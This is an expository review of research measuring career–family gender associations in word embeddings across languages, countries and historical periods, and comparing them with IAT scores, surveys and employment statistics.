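In one part of their study, Lewis and Lupyan avoided translation by training separate embeddings on British and American English. They compared these embeddings with IATs on 31 topics, such as career and family, urban and rural, or jocks and nerds. They predicted that an association stronger in one country's text would also be stronger among that country's participants. They registered this prediction before seeing the main data, which contained 25,523 tests by Americans and 1,522 by Britons.

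The results matched the prediction. In a model of individual scores, the interaction between country and text was about 2.9 standard errors from zero. Across the 31 topics, the difference between the two countries' texts correlated at 0.3 with the difference between their participants. With only 31 topics, the 95% interval for this correlation is wide, from about −0.06 to 0.59, and the data are very noisy because there were on average only 49 British tests per topic.

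The comparison strengthens the case for a link between text and IAT scores, because almost all the participants took the test in a language they speak daily. It provides little evidence about career and family, which is only one of the 31 topics. It also doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, if rural life has a different reputation in Britain than in the United States, both the writing and the reaction times would differ, even if neither affected the other.

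### Gendered job titles and grammatical gender

To test whether language influences people's gender associations or only reflects them, Lewis and Lupyan looked for features of language that speakers can't easily adapt to their opinions. A Finnish article arguing that men are unsuited to nursing would still use a gender-neutral word for *nurse*, while a Spanish article encouraging men to become nurses would have to use *enfermero* or *enfermera*. If gendered job titles go with stronger IAT scores, it is harder to argue that language only records what people already think.

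For each language, the researchers counted how many of 20 occupations have separate male and female titles, like *waiter* and *waitress*. Speakers of languages with more such pairs had higher IAT scores (r = 0.57, interval 0.22 to 0.79). Their explicit answers showed no reliable relationship with the number of pairs, as was also the case with the associations in text.

Grammatical gender is even harder to change than job titles, so the same argument predicts higher IAT scores among speakers of languages that have it. But Lewis and Lupyan found no reliable difference between speakers of 12 languages with grammatical gender and speakers of 13 without it. The two groups' average *D* scores differed by 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03.

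This result weakens the case for a causal role, because the feature that best fits that argument now has the weaker support. In 2018, Lewis and Lupyan predicted a difference and found one close to significance (p = 0.07) in a sample of 31 languages. It became significant once they excluded Hungarian and Hindi as outliers, and they treated it as evidence that language shapes gender norms. In the later study, the effect size was 0.29, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.13, so a moderate effect is still possible.

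Job titles are a less convincing test because speakers change them. English speakers have largely replaced *stewardess* with *flight attendant*, partly because attitudes changed. The titles also correlate only weakly with the career–family association in text, at 0.28 and 0.18, so if they affect people's associations, they apparently do so mostly in some other way. When Lewis and Lupyan put job titles and the association in text into one model, each predicted IAT scores separately, and together they accounted for 41% of the variation with the subtitles and 45% with Wikipedia.

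Gendered job titles clearly affect the vectors of the occupations themselves. *Secretary* is more gendered in Italian, which has separate male and female forms, than in English. Part of this difference is expected, because people use the female form when they write about women.

The two researchers have described the causal evidence with different emphasis. In the university announcement *Language May Undermine Women in Science and Tech*, Kish (2020) quotes Lupyan as saying that the relationship's survival under various controls "does suggest a causal influence". Lewis told Scientific American, in *How Dozens of Languages Help Build Gender Stereotypes*, that "we really don't have strong evidence for a causal claim". Lewis's description fits the data better, because controlling for age and income rules out only two of many possible common causes. Lewis proposed experiments that change the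 word patterns people encounter and then measure their stereotypes.

*Highly gendered languages are linked to larger personality differences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study in which men and women differed more in how they described their own personalities if they spoke a highly gendered language. The same problems with related languages and common causes apply to this link, and self-described personality is a different outcome from an association between women and family.

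### Stronger associations in richer and more individualistic countries

Napp's study compares the association in text with national statistics rather than test-takers' scores. It uses published fastText embeddings for 82 languages trained on Wikipedia and for 75 trained on Common Crawl. Napp assigned each language to the country whose residents contribute most to its Wikipedia edition. This is reasonable for Danish but crude for English, which is assigned to the United States, and for Bengali, which is assigned to Bangladesh although many of its speakers live in India.

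The average career–family effect size on Wikipedia across 82 languages was 0.35, far below the values for English names. If the sixteen gender words were divided at random, about a quarter of the divisions would score at least that high, so a typical language gives no clear result by itself. The average is much harder to attribute to chance. In some languages the association was reversed.

Napp's main measure is the raw difference, which avoids the distortions caused by dividing by the spread among words. Its correlation with Hofstede's individualism index, which scores how far a national culture puts the individual before the group, was 0.56 on Wikipedia and 0.60 on Common Crawl. The correlations with national income per person were 0.47 and 0.44. When Napp combined the career–family score with similar scores for mathematics and science, and entered individualism and income together, only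 individualism remained significant.

The English and Bengali Common Crawl embeddings illustrate these correlations. In English, every career word except *business* was closer to the male words, most strongly *career* and *salary*. Every family word except *relatives* was closer to the female words, most strongly *wedding* and *children*. The raw difference was 0.042. In Bengali, both sets were close to balanced, and the raw difference was −0.003. Bengali's lack of gendered pronouns can explain only part of this gap, because reducing the English figure to five-eighths would still leave 0.026.

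Napp also examined which words produce the pattern. On Wikipedia, female words were closer to family relative to career in more individualistic countries, by 0.43 standard deviations for each standard deviation of individualism. Male words showed no significant relationship with individualism. The portrayal of men may still differ between countries, because the separate results for male and female words depend on the baseline, as they did in the GloVe embedding that Wolfe and colleagues broke down. Suppose text from individualistic countries mentions both men and women more often in connection with family, which lowers every gender word's score by 0.01. If a stronger stereotype also raises male words by 0.01 and lowers female words by 0.01, the male words don't change and the female words fall by 0.02.

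In single-category tests, career, mathematics and science words together leaned further towards men in more individualistic countries, so the pattern involves career words as well as female words. Family words leaned further towards women on Wikipedia, but this result did not hold up on Common Crawl.

### Women's employment and the gender equality paradox

Napp found no robust relationship between the strength of the association and women's labour force participation or fertility. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the idea that embeddings mirror employment, which predicts a weaker association where more women have jobs. However, labour force statistics include women who farm or sell goods at a market, while the career list consists of words such as *executive*, *corporation* and *salary*. Women's share of office and professional jobs would be a fairer comparison.

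Unexpectedly, countries that rank as more equal on the gender gap index, which covers education, work, politics and health, had somewhat stronger associations in their text. So did countries where people express more egalitarian values. Both relationships mostly disappeared when Napp controlled for income or individualism, so equality itself may have little to do with them.

The findings resemble the gender equality paradox, in which some differences between men and women, such as those in personality, preferences and choice of occupation, are larger in richer and more equal countries. Lewis and Lupyan's data also fit this pattern. Higher national income went with a stronger association in text (r = 0.64 on Wikipedia), and in the 2018 version, IAT scores were higher in countries where women were more equal (r = 0.46).

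Napp discusses several explanations:

- Men and women may differ more in what they study and do in these countries, and the text may reflect it. The differences could come from preferences that people are freer to follow or from social influences on those preferences.
- People in individualistic societies may treat a mother's decision to stay at home as an expression of her personality, where people elsewhere would see an obligation. The same behaviour would then do more to reinforce a stereotype.
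- As belief in male superiority declines, a belief that the sexes are equal but different may take its place.

These explanations can all be true at once, and researchers can't distinguish them using the embeddings. The cosine between *woman* and *children* can be high whether writers describe childcare as a choice or a duty. The paradox also depends on which stereotype researchers measure. Napp points out that stereotypes placing men above women might be stronger in poorer countries, even if those about career and family are not.

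### How much could be measurement error

Translation errors tend to pull scores towards zero, because a wrong word usually has no connection with gender. These errors are probably more common in the languages of poorer countries, which would make richer countries look more stereotyped by comparison.

Napp's combined score for career, mathematics and science was on average twice as high in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as in other countries. By a rough calculation, errors in the word lists could explain the whole gap if three words in ten were useless on every list for the other countries and none were for the OECD. The raw difference in the other countries would then fall to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its true value. Three in ten seems too many for words like *man* and *family*, though less so for *executive*. In a language without gendered pronouns, the gender lists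 already lose three-eighths of their effect, so two useless words in ten on the other lists would be enough to halve the score.

Small corpora have a similar effect, because they produce noisier vectors and the languages of rich countries have more text online. Napp found similar results with ChatGPT's translations, with other word lists, among the largest contributors to Wikipedia, and after controlling for how heavily languages mark gender. Most importantly, the relationship also held within the OECD, where translation is generally good and text is plentiful. Measurement error therefore probably exaggerates the pattern without accounting for all of it.

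Differences in subject matter are harder to exclude. An English web crawl includes many company pages, job advertisements and wedding sites, the last often aimed at brides. A crawl in a language with less online commerce may contain proportionally more news or religious writing. The word *wedding* could then be more strongly associated with women in English because of what people publish online, even if speakers of both languages held the same beliefs about women. Napp found similar results in Wikipedia and Common Crawl, which reduces this concern, but Wikipedia's coverage also varies between languages.

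Relatedness between countries also remains a concern. Napp controlled for continent and language family, but the 2023 reanalysis of published correlations found that typical controls are too weak to prevent false positives.

### Comparing countries within one language

Studies that use only English text avoid translation and give less support to Napp's conclusion. In *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2020) trained a separate word2vec embedding on English tweets from each of 143 countries. Women tended to have more economic and political power in countries where words about work were more strongly associated with women. Where childcare words were more strongly associated with women, fewer women held professional and technical jobs, and more people agreed in surveys that men make better business executives.

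Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) give exact figures for 99 countries in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, also using tweets posted in 2018. The gender lean of workplace words accounted for 27% of the variation in women's position in professional and technical work, but only 8% of the variation in labour force participation. Lists of random words accounted for up to 9% of the variation in some statistics, so the 8% is no better than random words could produce. This fits the suspicion that career vocabulary tracks office work more closely than employment in general.

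The researchers selected the words on each list partly by how well those words predicted the statistic in a fifth of the countries, which inflates the percentages. Some embeddings are also based on very little text, as few as 98,000 tweets for Mauritius. And people who tweet in English from a country where few speak it at home are likely to be richer and better educated than others who live there.

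Results from textbooks are mixed. When Crawfurd and colleagues grouped their English-language textbooks by national income, words about home and appearance were most strongly associated with women in the low-income countries, such as Ethiopia and Afghanistan. This is the reverse of Napp's pattern. Work words were associated with men to a similar degree in most income groups, but less so in the upper-middle group. In many of these countries the government approves and supplies the books, so they may reflect official ideas of a proper family more than everyday writing does.

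Text written by language models doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found no correlation across 15 languages between how differently a model treated men and women and gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 multilingual models in English and 29 other European languages. In every language, the strongest stereotypes included that men are leaders and professional and that women are beautiful and empathetic. Because one model learns from many languages, patterns from English may carry over into the others, which would hide differences between the communities that speak them.

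A better test of Napp's conclusion would compare countries that share a first language but differ in income, such as Spain, Mexico and Bolivia. Researchers could use the same word list everywhere, sample the same kinds of text and give the IAT in Spanish. Lewis and Lupyan's comparison of Britain and the United States follows much the same plan, but those two countries are too similar in wealth and individualism to show whether either factor matters.

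## How the association has changed over time

Comparing texts in one language from different periods avoids translation problems, but the language and the kinds of books people publish also change. Jones, Amin and colleagues (2020), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, found that the career–family association in English books weakened between 1800 and 2000 but did not disappear. Scores on the gender–career IAT also fell between 2007 and 2018. It is much harder to say how fast the association in text is weakening, or whether texts, attitudes or women's employment changed first.

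### Training an embedding for each decade

Jones and colleagues used HistWords, a public set of embeddings trained on Google Books. Its makers divided the text by decade of publication and ran word2vec on each decade separately, ignoring words that occurred fewer than 500 times in that decade. The Google collection holds about 5.2 million books, roughly 4% of all books ever published, from more than 40 university libraries.

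Vectors from separate training runs can't be compared directly, because each run starts from random numbers and the whole space can end up turned in any direction. Suppose that training on text from one decade puts *woman* at (1, 0) and *office* at (0.6, 0.8). Training on another decade might produce the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with *woman* at (0, 1) and *office* at (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two vectors for *woman* is 0, as if the word's meaning had changed completely. But the cosine between *woman* and *office* is 0.6 in both decades, because turning all the vectors together doesn't change the angles between them.

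HistWords rotates each decade's vectors to match those of the 1990s as closely as possible, a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Researchers need this step to follow a single word through time. It doesn't change career–family scores, which only use cosines between vectors from the same decade.

Cosines can drift for reasons unrelated to gender, for example because some decades have much more text than others. Subtracting the cosines for female words from those for male words removes any drift that affects both equally. Jones and colleagues also built concepts from randomly chosen words and measured how the associations between them changed over the decades, repeating this 1,000 times. The changes for the real gender lists were outliers compared with these. This makes general drift an unlikely explanation, although random lists don't reproduce every feature of the gender words,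 such as *he* being more frequent than *she*.

### English books from 1800 to 2000

For each decade, the team calculated a "male gender bias" for the career words from the IAT by subtracting their average cosine similarity with female words from their average cosine similarity with male words. They used the same gender lists as Lewis and Lupyan, and did the same calculation for family, science and arts words. Overall, career and science words leaned male, and family and arts words leaned female.

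The average size of the four biases, ignoring direction, fell from 0.054 in the first decade to 0.019 in the last. Jones and colleagues describe this fall as nearly threefold, but that depends partly on the values in those two decades. Their fitted line shows a smaller drop of 0.0014 per decade, or about 0.027 in total, compared with 0.035 between the first decade and the last.

The career bias shrank by 0.0016 per decade and the family bias by 0.0015, so the raw difference between career and family words fell by about 0.058 from the 1800s to the 1990s. That fall is larger than the 0.042 difference that Napp found in a modern English web crawl with the same word lists, though the two studies used different training methods. Both trends are several standard errors from zero, but those standard errors are probably somewhat too small because the regression treats neighbouring decades as independent.

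### The "second shift" and the missing baseline

A narrower gap could mean that women moved towards career words, that men moved away from them, or both. Jones and colleagues fitted a separate line for each combination of gender and vocabulary. The last column of the table shows each trend minus the average of all four, which is 0.0010.

| Association | Change per decade | 95% interval | Relative to the average |
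|---|---|---|---|
| Female–career | +0.0016 | 0.0008 to 0.0023 | +0.0005 |
| Male–family | +0.0021 | 0.0009 to 0.0033 | +0.0010 |
| Female–family | +0.0006 | −0.0007 to 0.0019 | −0.0004 |
| Male–career | −0.0001 | −0.0011 to 0.0010 | −0.0011 |

Jones and colleagues found that women became more closely associated with careers and men with family, while the traditional associations of men with careers and women with family did not change significantly. They connect this to the "second shift", the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for the housework and childcare that women do after a day of paid work. Women took on more paid work, but men's share of domestic work grew only a little.

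Jones and colleagues predicted that the female–career association would grow faster than the male–family one, reflecting the "second shift" in which women took paid jobs but still did most of the housework. The estimated growth was instead higher for the male–family association, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). The researchers suggest that books may not state the expectation that women do both, that the change may have come after 2000, or that the method may not be able to support this analysis. Fitting a single straight line to two centuries is also a poor way to test for an effect of married women taking paid jobs in large numbers, which happened mostly in the twentieth century.

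The claim that the traditional associations stayed stable relies on the absolute level of the cosines, which can drift between decades for technical reasons. If such drift raised the cosines between gender words and these two vocabularies by 0.0010 per decade, the last column would show the real changes. Men would then have moved away from career words about as fast as they moved towards family words, and women would have moved slightly away from family words. Nobody knows whether 0.0010 is a better baseline than zero. The gap narrows under either baseline, but the asymmetry depends on which one is used.

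### Job words and women's share of jobs

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared embeddings with US census data. They used HistWords vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on a collection of texts balanced by genre. For each occupation, they measured how much closer its vector was to the average vector for female words than to the average for male words, and compared this with the percentage of women in the occupation minus the percentage of men.

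The two measures were significantly correlated in every decade, although the census difference accounted for only 12% of the variation in the decade with the weakest correlation. A single line fitted to all the decades accounted for 23.6%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49. Letting the line's height vary by decade raised this only to 29.8%, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women whether the text came from the 1920s or the 1980s. The census figures still left about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

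In every decade, the words for occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to the male words. This could reflect a stereotype of workers as men. Word frequency could also explain some of it, since Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words can be closer to male words even in shuffled text.

Garg and colleagues then averaged over the occupations with data for every decade. The average lean towards men shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of these jobs rose. The two curves match closely, but each has only nine points and trends upward, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. It would be more convincing to show that the job words that moved furthest towards women were those for the occupations women entered fastest.

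The gender associations of individual occupations changed in different ways. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition* (Sakai, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Kozlowski and colleagues in which *engineer* became less associated with men and *nurse* less associated with women during the twentieth century, while *journalist* shifted from male to female after the early 1950s. A general weakening of stereotypes would explain the first two changes but not the third, which looks more like a change in who did the job or who was expected to do it.

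### How changes in the books could distort the trend

Embeddings of text from the 1850s and the 1990s differ for reasons besides changes in how writers viewed men and women. Some of these reasons would exaggerate the decline in the association, and others would hide part of it.

Scientific and technical writing is likely to exaggerate the decline. University libraries hold a lot of it, and if its share grew, words such as *family* and *management* would more often have the technical meanings that probably lowered Chaloner and Maldonado's scores for biomedical articles. The association would then weaken even if novelists and journalists wrote exactly as before. Garg and colleagues' genre-balanced collection should be less affected by this problem, and it also shows a decline, though for occupations and only from the 1950s.

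Another problem is that some of the career words have changed meaning. In 1800, *executive* mostly referred to a branch of government, *corporation* often meant a town's governing body and *office* a public post. Nearly all the people in these positions were men, so the early career score probably measures politics as well as paid work. Jones and colleagues had good reasons to keep the lists fixed. There is no agreed way to choose the right words for each decade, and a change in score would be hard to interpret if the words changed too. But a fixed list can still measure different concepts in different decades.

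Scanning errors are probably most common in the oldest books. Until the early nineteenth century, printers used a long *s* that software can mistake for an *f*, turning *she* into *fhe* and *business* into *bufinefs*, while *he* is unaffected. Such errors make vectors noisier, which would tend to weaken the association in the first decades and hide part of the decline. They could also create a false increase. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) reports that the link between gender and career or family grew stronger over time in historical Caribbean newspapers. That may reflect a real change in colonial society, but better print in the later papers would also make the link appear stronger.

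Reprints can make the association appear to change later than it did. If a new edition of a Victorian novel counts as a book of the 1990s, the decade will look more traditional than what people were writing at the time. Wikipedia has a similar problem because old articles remain in each new version. *Is Wikipedia succeeding in reducing gender bias?* (2020) found that career words had come to lean less towards men only in recently written articles. Family words also appeared to lean less towards women than in 2006, but the change was no larger than for random sets of words.

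First names would be a poor choice for such long periods because names like Donna and Jeff are rare in books from 1850, and a name that survives may come to suggest an older generation. Jones and colleagues and Garg and colleagues avoid these problems by using words such as *she* and *son*. But the relative frequency of male and female words may also have changed. If *she* became more common relative to *he*, the artificial association of frequent words with men would shrink, which would account for some of the apparent decline.

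These objections make the size of the decline uncertain and its timing even more uncertain. They don't give a strong reason to think that the association in English books grew, because several of them, if correct, would mean the decline was larger than measured.

### Japan, China and text written since 2000

Sakai and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each year of Japanese books and magazines from 1900 to 1998. They scored each word by how much closer it was to female words than to male ones. Words for the home were associated with women at least as strongly at the end of the century as at the beginning. Words for work and politics became less associated with women before 1945 and more associated with them afterwards.

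In Japan, the gap between men and women narrowed for work but not for the home, while in English books it narrowed at about the same rate for both. The Japanese pattern therefore fits the second shift better than the English one does. A general drift in cosines can't easily explain the Japanese pattern, because the score is already a difference.

The Japanese result still needs some caution. The collection includes only out-of-copyright works, with far fewer from after about 1970, so the later embeddings are based on less text and perhaps on unusual kinds of text. Across 18 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.364 with women's share of the job in the census, so that share accounts for about 13% of the variation in the scores.

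Series that continue past 2000 are less directly comparable. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (Ma, Peng and Zhu, 2025) covers state-controlled media from 1950 to 2019. The portrayal of gender and economic class shifted sharply with political upheavals, while stereotypes about ethnicity, age and body type stayed stable. Because the state controlled these media, a shift may reflect a new official line more than a change in what people believed.

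*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) uses a different method. Researchers further trained language models on books from one decade at a time, from the 1950s to the 2010s, and compared their answers to prompts. Women's share of the answers about leadership rose from 4% to 12% in the 1990s. None of this work provides a career–family score for English books after 2000, so the best evidence on recent decades comes from studies of people.

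### Changes in reaction times and survey answers

The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed 1.4 million tests of gender stereotypes that visitors to the Project Implicit website took between 2007 and 2018. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Charlesworth reports that the implicit career–family stereotype fell by 13% and the explicit one by 19%. If the average *D* score began at about 0.4, close to the average in Lewis and Lupyan's data, a 13% fall is about 0.05, or roughly a seventh of the standard deviation among individuals.

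The decline appeared in nearly every demographic group, more than nine in ten American states, and more than eight in ten countries. This makes it less likely that the trend comes from one group, such as young liberals, becoming more common among the visitors.

The explicit figure is less reliable. *The Temporal and Directional Relationship Between Group-Level Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias* (Tang, Hehman and Chen, 2024) reports that average explicit scores suddenly dropped by two standard deviations in 2016, most likely because the website changed the format of its questions. Any estimate that spans 2016 depends on how researchers correct for this drop.

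Charlesworth estimates that at past rates the implicit stereotype would take at least 134 years to disappear. If the 13% decline over twelve years continued in a straight line, the remaining 87% would disappear in about 80 more years. Neither forecast deserves much trust. In a 2026 working paper, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji found that seven other biases, including those about race and sexuality, increased among Americans between 2021 and 2024, although earlier models had predicted further declines. The gender–career test was not among the seven, so it is unclear whether that stereotype kept declining.

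Opinion polls cover a longer period. Jones and colleagues review American surveys that asked, for example, whether it is better for the man to achieve outside the home while the woman looks after the family. Support for such arrangements fell quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, then the decline slowed or slightly reversed in the mid-1990s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Picture a top executive. If you see a woman you're not alone* cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who preferred a male boss fell from about six in ten in 1975 to less than half that by 2017.

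Beliefs about personality changed differently. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* covers 16 American polls, with 30,093 respondents, from 1946 to 2018. Over that period, people became more likely to see men and women as equally competent, but also more likely to see traits such as affection as more typical of women. They remained as likely to see ambition and courage as more typical of men. Someone can therefore stop objecting to women having careers and still think of them as the more caring sex, which may be one reason the association with family persists.

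### Whether texts, attitudes or employment changed first

Women's employment could change what people write, or writing could change attitudes and so encourage women to take different jobs. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which change came first. Embeddings trained on whole decades of text can't show that one change came three or four years before another, and reprints blur the dates further. Regular surveys of gender attitudes mostly began in the 1970s, so they cover only about three decades of the books Jones and colleagues studied.

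Garg and colleagues found that the adjectives associated with women changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other two neighbouring decades. Li, Bamler and Mandt, in *Quantifying Gender Bias Over Time Using Dynamic Word Embeddings*, likewise found that some words changed their gender association dramatically in the 1960s. Both teams connect these shifts with the women's movement. The movement was campaigning to change employment, law, attitudes and language at the same time, so the findings don't show which changed first.

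Tang and colleagues tested whether implicit or explicit bias changes first, using monthly averages of American IAT scores and explicit answers from 2007 to 2016. Lower implicit bias in one month predicted lower explicit bias in the next, and lower explicit bias also predicted lower implicit bias, so the study provides no evidence that either changes first. Different people took the test each month, so changes in who visited the site, such as more students during term, might also explain why one month's scores predicted the next. The study did not include data on text or employment.

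Japan after 1945 comes closest to a natural experiment, because much of the change came from outside. Under the American-led occupation, women voted for the first time in 1946, and laws of 1947 guaranteed equality and banned unequal pay. The association of work with men had been growing, but it began to weaken around the time of these reforms. Japanese books are unlikely to have led to the new laws. But defeat, censorship and a collapse in publishing came in the same years, and women were entering the workforce, so the association could have weakened in response to any of them.

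## Whether the association reflects language use, social reality or both

The historical record doesn't show whether texts, attitudes or employment changed first, so researchers have looked for other evidence of what the career–family association reflects. It could come from writers' habits, from how men and women divide paid work and care, or from what people believe about men and women. People may also learn the association from language and then repeat it in their own writing. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

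### Four explanations and what they predict

The most cautious explanation is that the score describes the text the embedding was trained on and need not match anything outside it. What people write depends on the occasion and the audience, and an embedding contains only what a program can extract from that writing. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that people write about heads more often than about kidneys, although this doesn't mean kidneys are rarer.

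A second possibility is that the text is broadly accurate. Men do more paid work, women do more caregiving, and writers mention people in connection with what they do. Caliskan and colleagues describe some of the associations they found as "simply veridical", meaning they match how jobs and first names are distributed between men and women.

The association may instead reflect shared beliefs about what men and women do, or should do, which influence people's writing even when nobody states them. Charlesworth and colleagues, including Banaji, hold this view and follow the sociologist Émile Durkheim in treating stereotypes as collective representations, systems of meaning that belong to a whole society. They argue that asking individuals for their opinions can't fully reveal these representations, so researchers should look at conversations, books and films.

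The idea of a loop also requires that people pick up associations from the language around them. Charlesworth and colleagues give the example of telling a child to "get mommy from the kitchen" or that "daddy is still at the office". They argue that a child who hears many such sentences learns where a parent is and also forms ideas about what mothers and fathers are like.

| What the association reflects | What we should then find |
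|---|---|
| Writing habits | Scores vary widely between kinds of text and match outside data poorly |
| How men and women live | Scores follow people's actual roles and vanish where the roles are equal |
| Shared beliefs | Scores follow people's beliefs, even where the beliefs are wrong |
| A loop between text and beliefs | Changing what people read changes their beliefs, and the beliefs outlast the facts |

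### Occupations and first names compared with official statistics

Caliskan and colleagues compared embeddings with employment statistics for 50 occupations. They scored each occupation in the GloVe web vectors with the single-category formula, where a higher score meant closer to female words. They then compared the scores with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women, using 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.83 to 0.94, so the relationship is strong even at the low end.

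They repeated the test with first names that both men and women have. A name's gender score correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 US census. They suggest that this correlation was lower than the one for jobs because the census data were older.

The way writers refer to individual people explains both results. When writers mention a particular nurse, they tend to use *he* or *she*, and they usually get it right. Over billions of words, the pronouns near *nurse* come to reflect who works as a nurse. The same happens with names, even if no one has an opinion about what men or women should be called.

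A high correlation shows that the embedding ranks jobs in roughly the right order, with roughly the right spacing. It doesn't show that the differences are the right size. In this invented example, the last three columns give the percentage of each text's mentions of a job that refer to women:

| Job | Women's actual share | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 20% | 5% | 40% | 10% |
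| Baker | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Librarian | 80% | 95% | 60% | 30% |

Text A exaggerates the differences between the jobs, Text B understates them, and Text C underrepresents women in all three, yet each column has a correlation of exactly 1 with the actual shares. The scores of Caliskan and colleagues can't be used to detect such errors either, because they are in standard deviations and no score corresponds to a particular percentage. An error like the one in Text C is plausible, since Garg and colleagues found that the words for jobs with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words.

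Other comparisons gave weaker correlations. Charlesworth and colleagues scored 82 occupations in their seven collections of speech, books and scripts, and found a correlation of 0.53 with men's share of each job in 1998 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.67). The correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.78 across collections and was 0.46 in young children's own speech. A weaker match is unsurprising because the collections are small and most of the books are much older than the job figures.

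Even a correlation of 0.90 doesn't show whether an embedding reflects actual employment or people's beliefs about it. Most people know roughly which jobs women do, so an embedding that reflected only their beliefs would also correlate strongly with the employment figures.

### Why job titles differ from career and family words

Job titles refer to people, which gives writers a reason to use *he* or *she*. *Salary* and *wedding* don't refer to people, so researchers can't compare these words' gender associations with a percentage of women. Before testing whether the career–family association is accurate, researchers have to decide which facts it should match.

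One social reality the association may reflect is participation in paid work. Charlesworth and colleagues cite World Bank estimates for 2019 that put 52% of women and 75% of men worldwide in the labour force, which includes people looking for work. (Their American figures are almost equal, at 67% and 68%, but the two may cover different age ranges.) They also cite the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to show that women are more likely than men to take on household responsibilities and to work in caregiving jobs. The direction of the association therefore matches the facts for both work and care.

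The worldwide figures also suggest how large the association with work should be. If writers mentioned men and women equally often, and mentioned everyone's work at the same rate, work words would occur 75/52, or about 1.4, times as often with men as with women. That is a difference of about half a bit in pointwise mutual information (PMI). A researcher could compare this with the PMI difference in a corpus whose writers come from the same population as the statistics. Researchers can't check an effect size of 1.81 this way, because it depends on how much the sixteen names vary in their associations.

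The facts explain some of the family words much less well. Men and women have about the same number of parents, cousins and other relatives, and most weddings have one bride and one groom. Yet *wedding* and *cousins* were among the words most strongly associated with women in the textbooks that Crawfurd and colleagues studied. Women may do more to plan weddings and keep in touch with relatives, which would make the association accurate in another sense, but that is a claim about how people spend their time, which employment figures can't confirm.

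The simplest factual explanation also fits poorly with Napp's comparison of countries, in which the association didn't track women's participation in the labour force.

### How writers leave out the ordinary

People seldom write down what their readers already assume, and they write a lot about what is unusual. Researchers call the resulting gap between text and reality reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) traces it to efficiency and cooperation, since speakers don't need to spell out knowledge they share. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that news articles mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

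Researchers can measure the problem using colours, because the real colours of objects are known. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) counted how often objects appear with colour words in large collections of text. Writers were less likely to mention any colour for objects that have only one typical colour. By most measures, the colours in the text also matched reality less well for these objects than for objects that come in several colours.

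Phrases such as *working mother* could have a similar effect on the career–family association. Suppose a town has 1,000 mothers and 1,000 fathers, and 600 of the mothers and 900 of the fathers have jobs. Reporters at the local newspaper think a job is worth mentioning for one in ten employed mothers and one in thirty employed fathers, so the paper prints 60 mentions of mothers with jobs and 30 of fathers with jobs. Work then appears twice as often with mothers as with fathers in the newspaper, although fathers are one and a half times as likely to have a job.

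Writers are more likely to point out that a doctor is a woman than that a doctor is a man, which may be why *doctor* leaned slightly female in the Wikipedia counts that Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed. But reporting habits can also strengthen the stereotype. If newspaper profiles mention the children of businesswomen but not those of businessmen, family words will move closer to words for women, even if both groups have equally large families.

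In most corpora, word embeddings associate men with career and women with family, so writers' habit of pointing out exceptions is evidently too weak to reverse the association there. The true association could still be stronger or weaker than the measured one. Correcting the measurement would require knowing how often writers mention the jobs and children of men and women whose lives are otherwise similar.

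Text can still contain the relevant information despite reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Large models such as GPT-3 did much better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgements. They could apparently infer ordinary facts that counts of neighbouring words obscure. Static embeddings depend on such counts, though shared neighbours may reduce the influence of a single phrase like *working mother*.

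### Men as the default person

Writers may also mention gender more often when a person is not a man. *ROBBIE* (2023) examined several collections of text used to train language models and found that, in most of them, more documents contain *female* than *male*, with the largest gaps in web pages and Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia corpus that Valentini and colleagues used, by contrast, *he* is more than three times as common as *she*. *ROBBIE* suggests that writers use *female* to mark a departure from a male default.

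Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested this idea with fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of web text. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as *person* and *humanity*, with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to those for men than to those for women, by 0.017 on average (d = 0.465). The same was true, to a lesser degree, of 538 personality traits and 252 verbs for things people do. The result was similar in GloVe vectors, and it held when the team removed words such as *he* and *man* that can refer to people of any gender.

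In theory, this pattern should have little effect on the career–family score. If words for men are closer to every word about people, career and family words both shift towards men, and the shifts cancel out unless one list is more about people than the other. In the IAT, the family list is probably more about people, since it includes *parents*, *children*, *cousins* and *relatives*. A male default would then make the measured association smaller.

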